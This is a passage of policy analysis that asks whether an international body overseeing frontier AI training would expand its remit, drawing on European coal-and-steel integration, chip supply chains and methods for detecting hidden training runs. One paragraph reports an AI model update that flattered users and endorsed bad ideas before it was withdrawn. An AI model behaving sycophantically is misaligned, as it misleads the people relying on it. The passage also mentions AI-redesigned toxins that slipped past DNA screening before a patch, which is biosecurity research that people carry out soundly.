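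This result is tentative because all members signed the treaty at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the treaty's effect from other events that year. It also counts less against Haas than against Monnet, because Haas and Lindberg were writing about officials, firms, unions and parties, and assumed that the public would go along. But public hostility does damage the process they described. Ruggie and colleagues argue that once parties start winning and losing votes over Europe, officials and lobbyists can no longer settle matters quietly among themselves.

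### From open borders to asylum rules

The clearest strong link is between passport-free travel and common rules on visas and asylum. Niemann and Schmitter give several reasons why governments acted on it. Free movement of people was the part of the single market that touched citizens' lives most directly, so leaders cared about achieving it. The Commission had warned in 1985 that the market would not work properly without it. A state that gave up its own border checks could see exactly what it was losing.

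Britain and Ireland belonged to the single market but kept their border checks and stayed out of the common visa rules. The pressure fell on the states that had given up their checks, as one would expect if the link was real. This also suggests that the Commission overstated its case, since the market in goods continued with two members outside the passport-free area.

Governments may have overrated the link too. Niemann and Schmitter cite the argument that borders had always been porous, so removing border checks changed less than people assumed. The Commission and the governments still repeated the link until hardly anyone questioned it, and their belief in it was enough for spillover.

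Governments also tried a separate arrangement first. In 1985 five of the ten member states agreed at Schengen, outside the Community's treaties, to remove checks at their shared borders. A further convention in 1990 added common visa rules and settled which state had to handle an asylum claim. The system had its own committee, and the Court of Justice had no jurisdiction over it. Governments brought it into the Union's law only with the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, and they kept their vetoes over most visa and asylum decisions for the first five years.

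In the same negotiations, governments refused to do the equivalent for trade in services. Several saw the benefit of letting the Community negotiate on services with the rest of the world, but they feared that the Commission would use the new power to regulate domestic services indirectly. The prospect of spillover therefore helped to prevent the first step. Businesses also gave little support, because the trade rules were obscure and the stakes looked low, and the Commission was divided and pushed too hard. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

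The number of subjects a body already handles may matter too. Niemann and Schmitter report a calculation by the political scientist Paul Pierson that a body dealing with n subjects has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of them. Four subjects make six pairs, and eight make twenty-eight. Many pairs will be unrelated, but a body with more subjects has more chances to find that one of its policies is upsetting another. The reference body would have a single subject and therefore no pairs, so any pressure to expand would have to come from its ties to matters that others control.

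### Conditions to apply to AI

The European cases suggest five conditions, each a matter of degree, under which spillover is likely. The services case suggests that governments may refuse to start a task if they can foresee where it will lead.

- Members care a great deal about the original task, which for the reference body is oversight of frontier training runs.
- The link to the second subject is strong, and governments believe that it is, as with open borders and visas.
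- Organised groups gain from joint rules on the second subject and can easily see what they gain. Companies that want one rulebook are the likeliest candidates.
- The institution can propose. An agency that may only inspect and report has a harder time putting a new subject in front of ministers, and even the Commission did best when a powerful member backed it.
- No cheaper separate arrangement would do. If a side agreement or a narrow rule solves the problem, governments can be expected to choose that first, as they usually did for coal and steel.

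## Does AI's use in every sector force an AI body into those sectors?

Freight rates, turnover taxes and a few other links tied coal and steel to the rest of the economy. AI appears to have many more links, because hospitals, banks and software firms can all use the same model. Economists call technologies with such wide uses general-purpose.

*General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, describes technologies that spread to most sectors, keep improving, and make research in the sectors that use them more productive. Factories that replaced a central steam engine with electric motors, for example, could put each machine where the work needed it, and much of the gain came from the new layouts. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that these technologies open up opportunities but rarely offer finished solutions, so each sector has to do a good deal of inventing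 for itself.

In EU law, "general-purpose" describes a single product. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can build into their own products. A model can meet this definition before anyone has used it. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. The reference body would register training runs before there was anything to sell, so it could not adopt the EU's wording unchanged.

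### How far AI has spread

Whether AI is general-purpose in the economists' sense depends on who uses it. Three surveys break down AI adoption by sector. *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (data.europa.eu) covers the EU, *Türkiye yapay zekayı en çok bilişimde, en az inşaatta kullanıyor* (Milliyet, 2026) covers Türkiye, and *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) covers the United States.

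| Share of firms using AI (percent) | EU, 2025 | Türkiye, 2026 | United States, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | over 60 | 63.7 (telecoms, programming and IT) | 39.7 |
| Finance and insurance | – | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Retail | – | 12.7 (with wholesale) | about 14 |
| Transport and storage | generally below 12 | 9.7 | – |
| Construction | generally below 12 | 6.9 | – |
| All firms | 20 | 14 | 19.8 |

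The surveys ask different questions, so it is safer to compare sectors within a column than countries across a row. Firms in every sector listed use AI, though in some sectors few do. Use is also growing fast. In Germany, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from Destatis, the national statistics office. The American figure for all firms had reached 25 percent by the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

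Much of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 percent of American firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

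The gap between 69 percent and the American 20 or 25 percent shows how much the answer depends on who is asked and how. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a change in the wording of one survey. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September of that year about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30 percent of them said yes.

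A bigger problem for an AI body is that the surveys count all kinds of AI. The American questionnaire gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so a warehouse with a ten-year-old forecasting program could truthfully report using AI. The reference body would oversee only the handful of models above its compute threshold, and no survey here measures how many firms depend on those models.

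### Electricity went everywhere too

Electricity also reached every sector, and states did not set up a world regulator for everything that runs on it. National commissions oversee power companies, product-safety authorities cover toasters, and medical regulators cover X-ray machines. The International Electrotechnical Commission, founded in 1906, writes common technical standards but has no authority over the factories and hospitals that follow them.

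A technology used in every sector can still be governed sector by sector. Spillover depends on whether the joint task would fail if the linked matter stayed under national control. A regulator of power stations, for example, can do its job without knowing how surgeons use electric scalpels.

The EU drew a similar line for AI. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* calls for the notion of a general-purpose model to be "set apart from the notion of AI systems", the products that companies build with models. According to the European Commission, developers of the models with the most serious risks must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that sell a system for use in hospitals or banks have separate duties that depend on the use. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the others.

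A legal line between models and systems doesn't prove that the two can be kept apart in practice. Four uses of AI give a better idea of whether they can. Two are ordinary, and two are close to the dangers a frontier-AI body would exist to prevent.

### Diagnosis and credit

If a program for reading chest X-rays missed more tumours in women than in men, patients would suffer and a medical regulator should act. The reference body could still use all its powers without data from the hospital, and it would probably never have heard of the program. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most such devices do one job and need far less training compute than the threshold.

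Frontier models are nevertheless entering medicine, for example to draft notes and summarise records. If the body could halt covered models already in use, an order could deprive hospitals of a tool their staff relied on, so health ministries would want a say before any such order. A notice period, or an exemption for hospitals until they found a replacement, would address that concern without giving the body any authority over medicine.

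Credit is even easier to separate. Lenders mostly score applicants with statistical models far too small to register. If a model treats some borrowers unfairly, the authorities that already supervise lending can act under existing law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that it had failed to check whether its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, among others. She used the state's ordinary consumer-protection powers and needed no access to a frontier developer.

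Later that year the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with existing banking law. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. This evidence comes from one region, and from an authority with an interest in keeping its role, but it is consistent with the Massachusetts case. Countries also disagree about what fair lending requires, so a common body would have to settle a political argument that could otherwise be avoided.

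### Orders for DNA

The link to biology is closer. A frontier model might help someone design or grow a dangerous virus, and the reference body would test for this ability. To act on the model's advice, the person may need DNA, which commercial laboratories make and ship to order. Many of them compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well screening software detects dangerous proteins that have been redesigned with AI. They used freely available design programs to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other proteins of concern. They tried to change each protein's sequence enough to escape detection while keeping its shape and therefore, probably, its function. Some of the screening software missed many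 of the altered versions. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on a patch, and the patched tools caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The study was done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

The design programs in that study were specialised models, well below the level of compute that a frontier body would look for, so the reference body would have missed them. The makers and users of screening software repaired the weakness.

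If screening stayed national, a customer refused by one laboratory could order from a country without checks, much as an importer could have brought in foreign steel through the member with the lowest duty. National rules can be uneven. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace it.

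The reference body could still do its own work without good DNA screening everywhere, but it could not rely on screening as a second barrier. With good screening, its staff might accept a model that gives somewhat useful advice about viruses, because the user would still struggle to get the DNA. Without it, they would have to judge the same model more harshly, and members would have more models halted.

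That is a functional link, but it doesn't mean the AI body should inspect DNA laboratories. Governments could agree on a screening standard through health or trade bodies, and the AI body would only need to know which countries met it. In Schmitter's terms, this would be spill-around. IBBIS, a foundation in Geneva, already develops screening tools and standards for international use.

### Flaws that models find in software

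Software vulnerabilities are errors in a program that let an attacker break in. A model that finds them can help the program's owners repair it, or help a criminal. A frontier body would want to measure this ability, but the test itself can produce dangerous information.

Inspectors who test a strong AI model on real code should expect it to find real security flaws, and they would then hold a list of ways to break into other people's computers. The clearest example comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose AI Cyber Challenge competition ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones.

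If countries kept control of how vulnerabilities are handled, the body could still finish its tests. It could report vulnerabilities to the people who maintain the software and wait before publishing them, as many security researchers do, often for 90 days. From its first day, it would need a rule about who sees its list of vulnerabilities and for how long, but it would not need authority over how banks or electricity companies update their computers.

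However, the system that would receive those reports is fragile. The main public catalogue of known flaws, CVE, depends on US government funding. In April 2025 the contract of MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs it, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened a European database the following month. If a frontier model found thousands of serious flaws in a week, software maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not repair them all before others found them. The body might then want to delay the model's release until enough flaws were repaired, and its decision would depend on how quickly companies in every sector could install the repairs.

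This is the strongest of the four links, because the body's own decision would wait on work that it didn't control. But the same facts would make governments cautious about sharing, as intelligence services can use unpublished flaws. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. If China and the United States were both members, each would worry that the other's inspectors were passing the list of flaws to their own government. They would probably limit the body to counting the flaws and leave the details with the developer. A body made up of allies could share more, although allies also spy on each other.

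### One model, the same fault everywhere

The cases so far treat sectors one at a time. The best argument for widening starts from the possibility that all of them use the same faulty model. Unlike electric current, a model can bring mistakes about medicine or lending into the sectors that use it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. The fault had reached users in many occupations at once, and OpenAI removed it for all of them in one step, which dozens of sector regulators acting separately could hardly have done.

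Switching AI suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, well above chance. The correlation was high even between accurate models from different companies. These were benchmark questions, and the pattern may differ in a hospital, but the finding weakens the idea that a bank and its competitor are protected because they bought different products.

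Correcting a fault in a general-purpose model can raise questions about particular sectors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model summarises files and marks the summaries that may be wrong. On one setting it marks 5 summaries in 100 and leaves 2 bad ones unmarked. On a more cautious setting it marks 30 and leaves 1 bad one unmarked. A cancer ward would probably accept 25 extra checks to catch one more error, but a shop's complaints desk probably would not. If the developer can build in only one setting, whoever orders the correction has to choose between the ward's needs and the shop's. A body that gave such orders would soon need doctors on its staff, and hospitals, insurers and retailers would start to lobby it.

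The High Authority's review of German coal discounts had similar side effects in other sectors, but the High Authority was responsible for coal prices. The reference body would be responsible for the accuracy of summaries only if its members decided to give it that job.

Customers also don't usually have to accept a single setting. A hospital's supplier can give the model different instructions, train it further or have a nurse check every summary. The sector regulator can require these measures, using what it knows about the harm an error would do. It can take the AI body's test results as one input, much as an aircraft inspector uses a laboratory's report on a metal. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build on them.

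This answer works well for medicine and banking, which have strong regulators in most rich countries. It is weaker when regulators need tests that the reference body does not already run. The body would test whether a model helps with weapons and hacking, which would reveal little about whether it reads blood tests correctly. Sector regulators would therefore ask for other tests, and the body's staff might be glad to run them. If the results remained advice, this would not be spillover in Schmitter's sense.

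Private use is the other weak point, because there may be no regulated firm between the model and the person. About a quarter of Europeans had used generative AI, which produces text and images on request, for private purposes in the previous three months, according to data.europa.eu. Someone at home may ask a chatbot about a lump without involving a hospital, doctor or medical device. Consumer authorities could handle such cases, but in many countries they have little access to the developer. Complaints about these uses would be the most likely to reach the AI body.

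### Which conditions hold

Members of the reference body would presumably care about overseeing frontier training, or they would not have created the body. The other conditions for spillover are mostly missing. Overseeing frontier training is only weakly linked to medical diagnosis and credit. Its link to DNA synthesis and software vulnerabilities is strong enough to require cooperation but not joint control. In each case a less demanding arrangement than joint control exists, such as a notice period, a screening standard or a rule on who may see a list of flaws. The body would also have no right to propose new subjects to its members.

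Organised support for an AI body is harder to judge. Banks and hospitals already have regulators they know, so they have little reason to ask for another. National officials might have more reason. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports OECD findings that governments are moving from technology-neutral rules towards technology-specific ones, and that AI was the technology their 2025 policies mentioned most often. Among countries with a national digital strategy, 60 percent had put a dedicated digital ministry in charge of it, up from 24 percent in 2016. Officials from such ministries, meeting regularly at an AI body, may see AI as a single subject, while a health ministry sees its medical uses as part of medicine. Lindberg expected such contacts to shift expectations, but a digital ministry would still have to win the argument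 against the health and finance ministries at home.

Much would depend on how the founders worded the body's task. If its task were to oversee frontier training runs, DNA laboratories would remain outside its authority, since it could do that job whatever the laboratories did. But if it had to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, every gap in DNA screening would be a failure of the body, and its director would have good reason to ask for authority over the laboratories.

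## Do chips and computing power link sectors as coal and steel did?

AI's users are spread across the economy, but a few companies make the chips that every frontier developer needs. That ties the reference body more closely to the chip trade than to hospitals or banks. Its inspectors can't tell whether a company is training a model above the threshold unless they know where the chips are and who is using them.

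### From the lithography machine to the power station

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China design most AI chips. The American firms send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and is the most expensive part of the chip.

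TSMC then joins memory and processor in a single package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that TSMC's packaging lines were the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American designers took nearly all of the lines' output. Cloud companies install most of the finished chips in data centres, and local grids supply the power. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load.

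The table's memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The other shares are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI.

| Step | Suppliers | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | ASML makes all of them |
| Fabrication | 1 for nearly all AI chips | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) |
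| Packaging | 1 for the leading chips | TSMC |
| Chip design | 5 large ones | Nvidia, over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
| Data centres | Many owners | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of capacity |
| Electric power | Many local suppliers | None dominates |

TSMC's lead looks smaller in statistics that cover all contract chipmaking. Counterpoint Research put its share of that broader market at 73 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9 and 5.4 percent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan.

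Belfield contrasts the AI chain with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods with both civilian and military uses, each made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chain have one to three manufacturers. The contrast holds for the first four rows of the table but not for data centres and power, where the training happens.

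A single supplier can also depend on many others. ASML buys from more than 5,000 suppliers, including the German lens maker Zeiss, according to the Global Governance Institute's short commentary *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (2026). An authority would need only ASML's sales records to track where its lithography machines went, but it would have to deal with firms all over the world to maintain the supply. The High Authority had both kinds of task in coal and steel, since it collected data on output and could lend money for new mines and mills.

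### What inspectors would need to know

A company hiding a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100, the 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days, assuming it reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice. Four kinds of record could reveal the run.

Belfield thinks a register of advanced AI chips could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would carry a unique number, and sellers and resellers would log every transfer. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Belfield and colleagues estimate that these chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the register would hardly affect the trade in phones or cars.

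Smuggling makes chips harder to track, because a seller's records may show smuggled chips as lawful sales to a buyer somewhere else. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and would be enough for about twenty of the runs described above at the same time. Customs records are sometimes more revealing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

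The body would therefore want customs data, including from countries that have no frontier developer. Members could supply this data while keeping their own tariffs and export licences. But if one member let dealers resell chips without reporting them, the body would lose track of chips that passed through that country, the same problem as with the Community's steel duties. Members would need a common reporting rule, which they could limit to AI chips.

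The second kind of record is evidence from inside data centres, which the reference body may already enter. Belfield describes a way to check chips remotely as well. An inspector sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with an undeclared training run will not respond in time. This shows whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The response time also helps to locate the chip, because a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through optical fibre.

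Some of these checks would work much better if manufacturers built security features into the chips, which members would have to require. That would be a new power, but over only one product. Allies could probably agree on it. China might not, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "back doors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

Cloud records matter because a company can train a model on chips that it doesn't own. When Belfield wrote in 2024, American firms had to tell their government about large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. Those duties rested largely on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the body couldn't count on receiving the same reports. A chip register wouldn't fill the gap. American controls generally allow Chinese firms to use chips in foreign data centres, so Epoch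 AI leaves rented computing power out of its smuggling estimates.

A customer could also split the 32,000 chips among three cloud companies in three countries, under three names. Each company would see a client renting about 11,000 chips and might have no reason to report it. To catch this, cloud companies would have to find out who really controls their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and send the answers to one place. Of the four kinds of record, this one comes closest to requiring a common policy, because it puts a duty on a whole industry and members' privacy and secrecy laws differ. But a rule that began at several thousand chips would affect few contracts and leave the rest of the cloud business to national law.

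Power data are easier to share. In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and required 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the hidden run would need about 48 megawatts, as much as 40,000 households use. An electricity company would know about a customer of that size, and inspectors could use its figures to decide where to look, but the figures wouldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions.

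Members could report how much energy large sites use without pooling any energy policy. But energy does affect who would have to join. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote in June 2026 that grid capacity, permits and political opposition were increasingly limiting construction in the United States, while Gulf states were offering energy and capital to attract developers. If frontier training moved to the Gulf, the body would need those states as members.

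### Counting chips or deciding who gets them

The body described so far only needs to know where chips are, but Belfield would also use chips to enforce the rules. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that his International AI Agency had found compliant. A state that came back into compliance could buy them again.

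Control over this one input could keep the body's remit small, because the body could put pressure on a country without trade sanctions or any authority over how its banks and hospitals use AI. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI, so withholding them would do little harm to anyone else. Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. But for the leading chips Epoch AI studied, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so a country with a large stock of new chips could keep training for some time after sales stopped.

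The same control could also draw the body into industrial policy, because chips are scarce. TSMC also makes smartphone and PC chips on its most advanced production lines, and the four American designers took only about 11 percent of the world's capacity on such lines in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects AI's share to grow as new designs move to more advanced lines. Memory makers also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and demand for AI chips raised prices in those industries in 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through 2027. A body that approved chip sales would choose which buyers went without, and those buyers would ask it to consider their economic needs.

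American export controls show how rules on one product can spread to others. The earliest rules covered chipmaking equipment and certain named companies. The government added advanced AI chips in general in October 2022, high-bandwidth memory later, and Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Some of the rules also apply to foreign companies such as Samsung, which shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American restrictions closed off most of that market.

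In June 2026 the controls expanded to AI models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

US export policy now also takes domestic chip supply into account. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. But Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that an exporter must show the sales will not reduce the capacity available to American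 customers. Applying this security rule therefore requires someone to judge the world's memory supply. Research grants also depend on scarce chips, and CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, wants Congress to pay for computing power for researchers whom rising chip prices might shut out.

This is the best evidence that chips create functional spillover, but it comes from a single government that already had authority over all these subjects. That government has also reversed itself several times, including by loosening the H20 rule and lifting the controls on Anthropic's models. An international body would need its members' consent for each new subject, and chip exports are among the last things Washington would hand over.

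Under a narrower arrangement, the body would report which countries meet its standards and governments would decide on licences. Belfield's plan divides the work this way by keeping the chips agreement separate from the agency. The agency would still come under more pressure. If a country's access to billions of dollars of chips depended on the agency's report, its government would dispute the findings, and members would want tighter rules of evidence and perhaps a court. In Schmitter's terms that would be build-up, because the agency would gain authority over its original subject.

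### Who needs whom

The coal and steel bargain was a rough exchange in which France and Germany could each hurt the other by leaving. French steelworks in Lorraine had iron ore nearby but too little coal suitable for coke, the fuel of blast furnaces, and bought much of it from the Ruhr. German mills needed French ore less, since they could also buy it from Sweden, but the German government needed French consent to end the Allies' postwar limits on its heavy industry.

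Computing power is much less evenly distributed. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 percent and the EU at 5 percent. Their source was May 2025 data on large AI clusters, in which Epoch AI found the same American and Chinese shares. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate using customs records. It found that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The two methods are too different to show that China's share has fallen. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China by the first estimate and about seven times as much by the second.

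Most members would therefore have little to offer in a trade of computing power for computing power. But the countries that use the chips depend on the countries that make them. Brookings points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, optics, wafers and memory to the American industry, and depend in turn on American processors, models and cloud services. The United States and these allies therefore have something like the old exchange of coke for consent.

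The Global Governance Institute's commentary calls ASML Europe's strongest choke point and argues that Europe should exploit it, but Brookings warns that using such choke points to apply pressure would invite a confrontation with Washington. If Europeans did use ASML to win concessions in an AI body, trade in lithography machines would become part of that body's negotiations. Because the reference body covers only one subject, it would have little else to put into a package deal.

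Taiwan is the most important manufacturer in the chain, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and a body that included China could hardly admit it. The reference body deals directly with companies, so TSMC might report its sales even if Taiwan were not a member, if the Taiwanese authorities allowed it.

The dependence is mostly on China's side. According to Epoch AI, China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Members of the coal and steel pool got access to one another's supplies, whereas the United States and its allies use export controls to keep chips from China. A body that included both countries would therefore face an argument over those controls from the start. China would probably ask for relief in return for inspections, and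 Belfield presents his chips agreement partly as a way to get such relief.

If smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power, inspectors at a large Chinese data centre might find Nvidia chips that export controls barred from sale in China. Washington would want the serial numbers, and Beijing would refuse entry if it expected inspectors to pass them on. The AI body's members would need a rule that kept evidence of smuggling out of inspection reports, or an amnesty for chips already installed. Either would add a rule that affected export policy, but it could stay as small as the High Authority's rule on steel price lists.

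### A share of the benefits

Most countries have neither frontier developers nor an important place in the chip supply chain. Abecassis and colleagues say these countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country adopts American or Chinese AI, the supplier's government can restrict the service or use it to gather data. If it holds back, it may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. Their blueprint argues for a joint project by middle-sized powers, which gives them reason to make the choice look stark, but the suspension of Anthropic's models shows that access can end abruptly.

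Countries with few data centres would gain little from inspection except some protection against accidents elsewhere. A body made up only of chip-rich states could ignore this, but a wider one would need these countries' cooperation, for example on customs data or to stop developers from moving training runs to a place without rules. They can therefore be expected to ask for something in return.

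Belfield's agency would offer it from the start, since its tasks include promoting AI. Among the large states, France has been the keenest on sharing. The head of its 2025 AI summit backed proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

How far this would widen an AI body's remit depends on what its members share. Shared money is the easiest to keep within one sector. The High Authority taxed coal to support high-cost Belgian mines, and the scheme never went beyond coal. An AI body might likewise put a levy of 1 percent, the ceiling in the 1951 treaty, on registered training runs. The blueprint projects that the leading run of 2026 will cost $1.1 billion. Twenty runs a year at that price, a generous assumption, would yield $220 million, or about 4 percent of the $5.7 billion the blueprint projects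 for a leading computing cluster. That would pay for training courses and some rented computing time, but would fall far short of the demands.

Sharing computing power would be harder to keep within one policy area. The body would have to decide which countries got chips or time on them, where to put new data centres and who should pay for the electricity, which are questions of industrial and energy policy. Sharing the use of models would lead it into particular sectors. If members promised poorer countries help with crop diseases or tuberculosis, the body would need staff who knew about farming and medicine, and agriculture and health ministries would have a reason to attend its meetings. Members would have chosen this wider remit deliberately, and if it came through the founding treaty, it would be part of the original bargain and not evidence of spillover.

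Governments could also give the task to a separate fund or laboratory. The blueprint proposes a partnership to build frontier models, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. Members would pool computing power, researchers and data, and the project would have to register its larger training runs with the reference body, as any other developer would.

Such a project would not end the dependence it is meant to cure. Noetra, a Japanese initiative with 44 investors that is building models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that these chips remain exposed to American jurisdiction. The EU has opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. With a gap that large, demand for a share of American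 computing power is likely to continue whatever the middle powers build.

### Pax Silica

Governments have already begun to cooperate on the chip chain, without any AI body. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, energy, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. According to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, the first signatories of the Pax Silica declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India followed in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), which France had at first opposed. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, and Brookings counted 24 a few weeks later.

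The range of subjects shows that governments see chips, energy and minerals as linked, a belief that Niemann and Schmitter treat as a condition of spillover. But the signatories only issued a declaration, and created no High Authority that could order a mine to produce gallium or a government to build a power line. In Schmitter's terms, their cooperation has a wide scope but a low level of authority. Export controls, by contrast, are binding, but each government issues its own licences, often under American pressure.

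Both arrangements make it less likely that the reference body would spill over into the chip trade. If it asked for authority over exports, members could answer that they already had somewhere to discuss them. That would be spill-around, with the separate forum in place before the AI body existed. A body made up of American allies could have the same members as Pax Silica, however, and its staff would then be working on data that Pax Silica wanted. If governments ever gave Pax Silica binding powers, the obvious step would be to merge the two, as the European Communities merged their executives in 1967.

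Pax Silica could also limit who joins an AI body. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would tell the 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

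If Washington did enforce such a rule, most chip-making countries would not feel free to join a frontier-AI body that included China without an explicit American exemption. Without those countries, the body would lack the sales records its inspections depend on.

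## What difference does private ownership make?

The chipmakers whose sales records inspectors would need are private companies, and so are the American developers of frontier models. The coal and steel industry was also partly private in 1952, and the share that governments owned varied from country to country.

| Country | Coal | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Private | Private |
| France | Nationalised in the 1940s | Private |
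| West Germany | Mostly private, some state-held | Mostly private, some state-held |
| Italy | Little output, mostly from state-controlled mines | Roughly half state-held |
| Luxembourg | None | Private |
| Netherlands | More than half from state mines | Mainly one firm, with the state among its shareholders |

The treaty let member states decide who owned their coal and steel companies, and its rules applied to state-owned and private companies alike. France's nationalised coal company owed the High Authority the same levy as a private mine in the Ruhr and had to publish its prices in the same way. AI differs from coal and steel less in who owns the companies than in how few of them build frontier models, how few countries they work in and how easily they can move.

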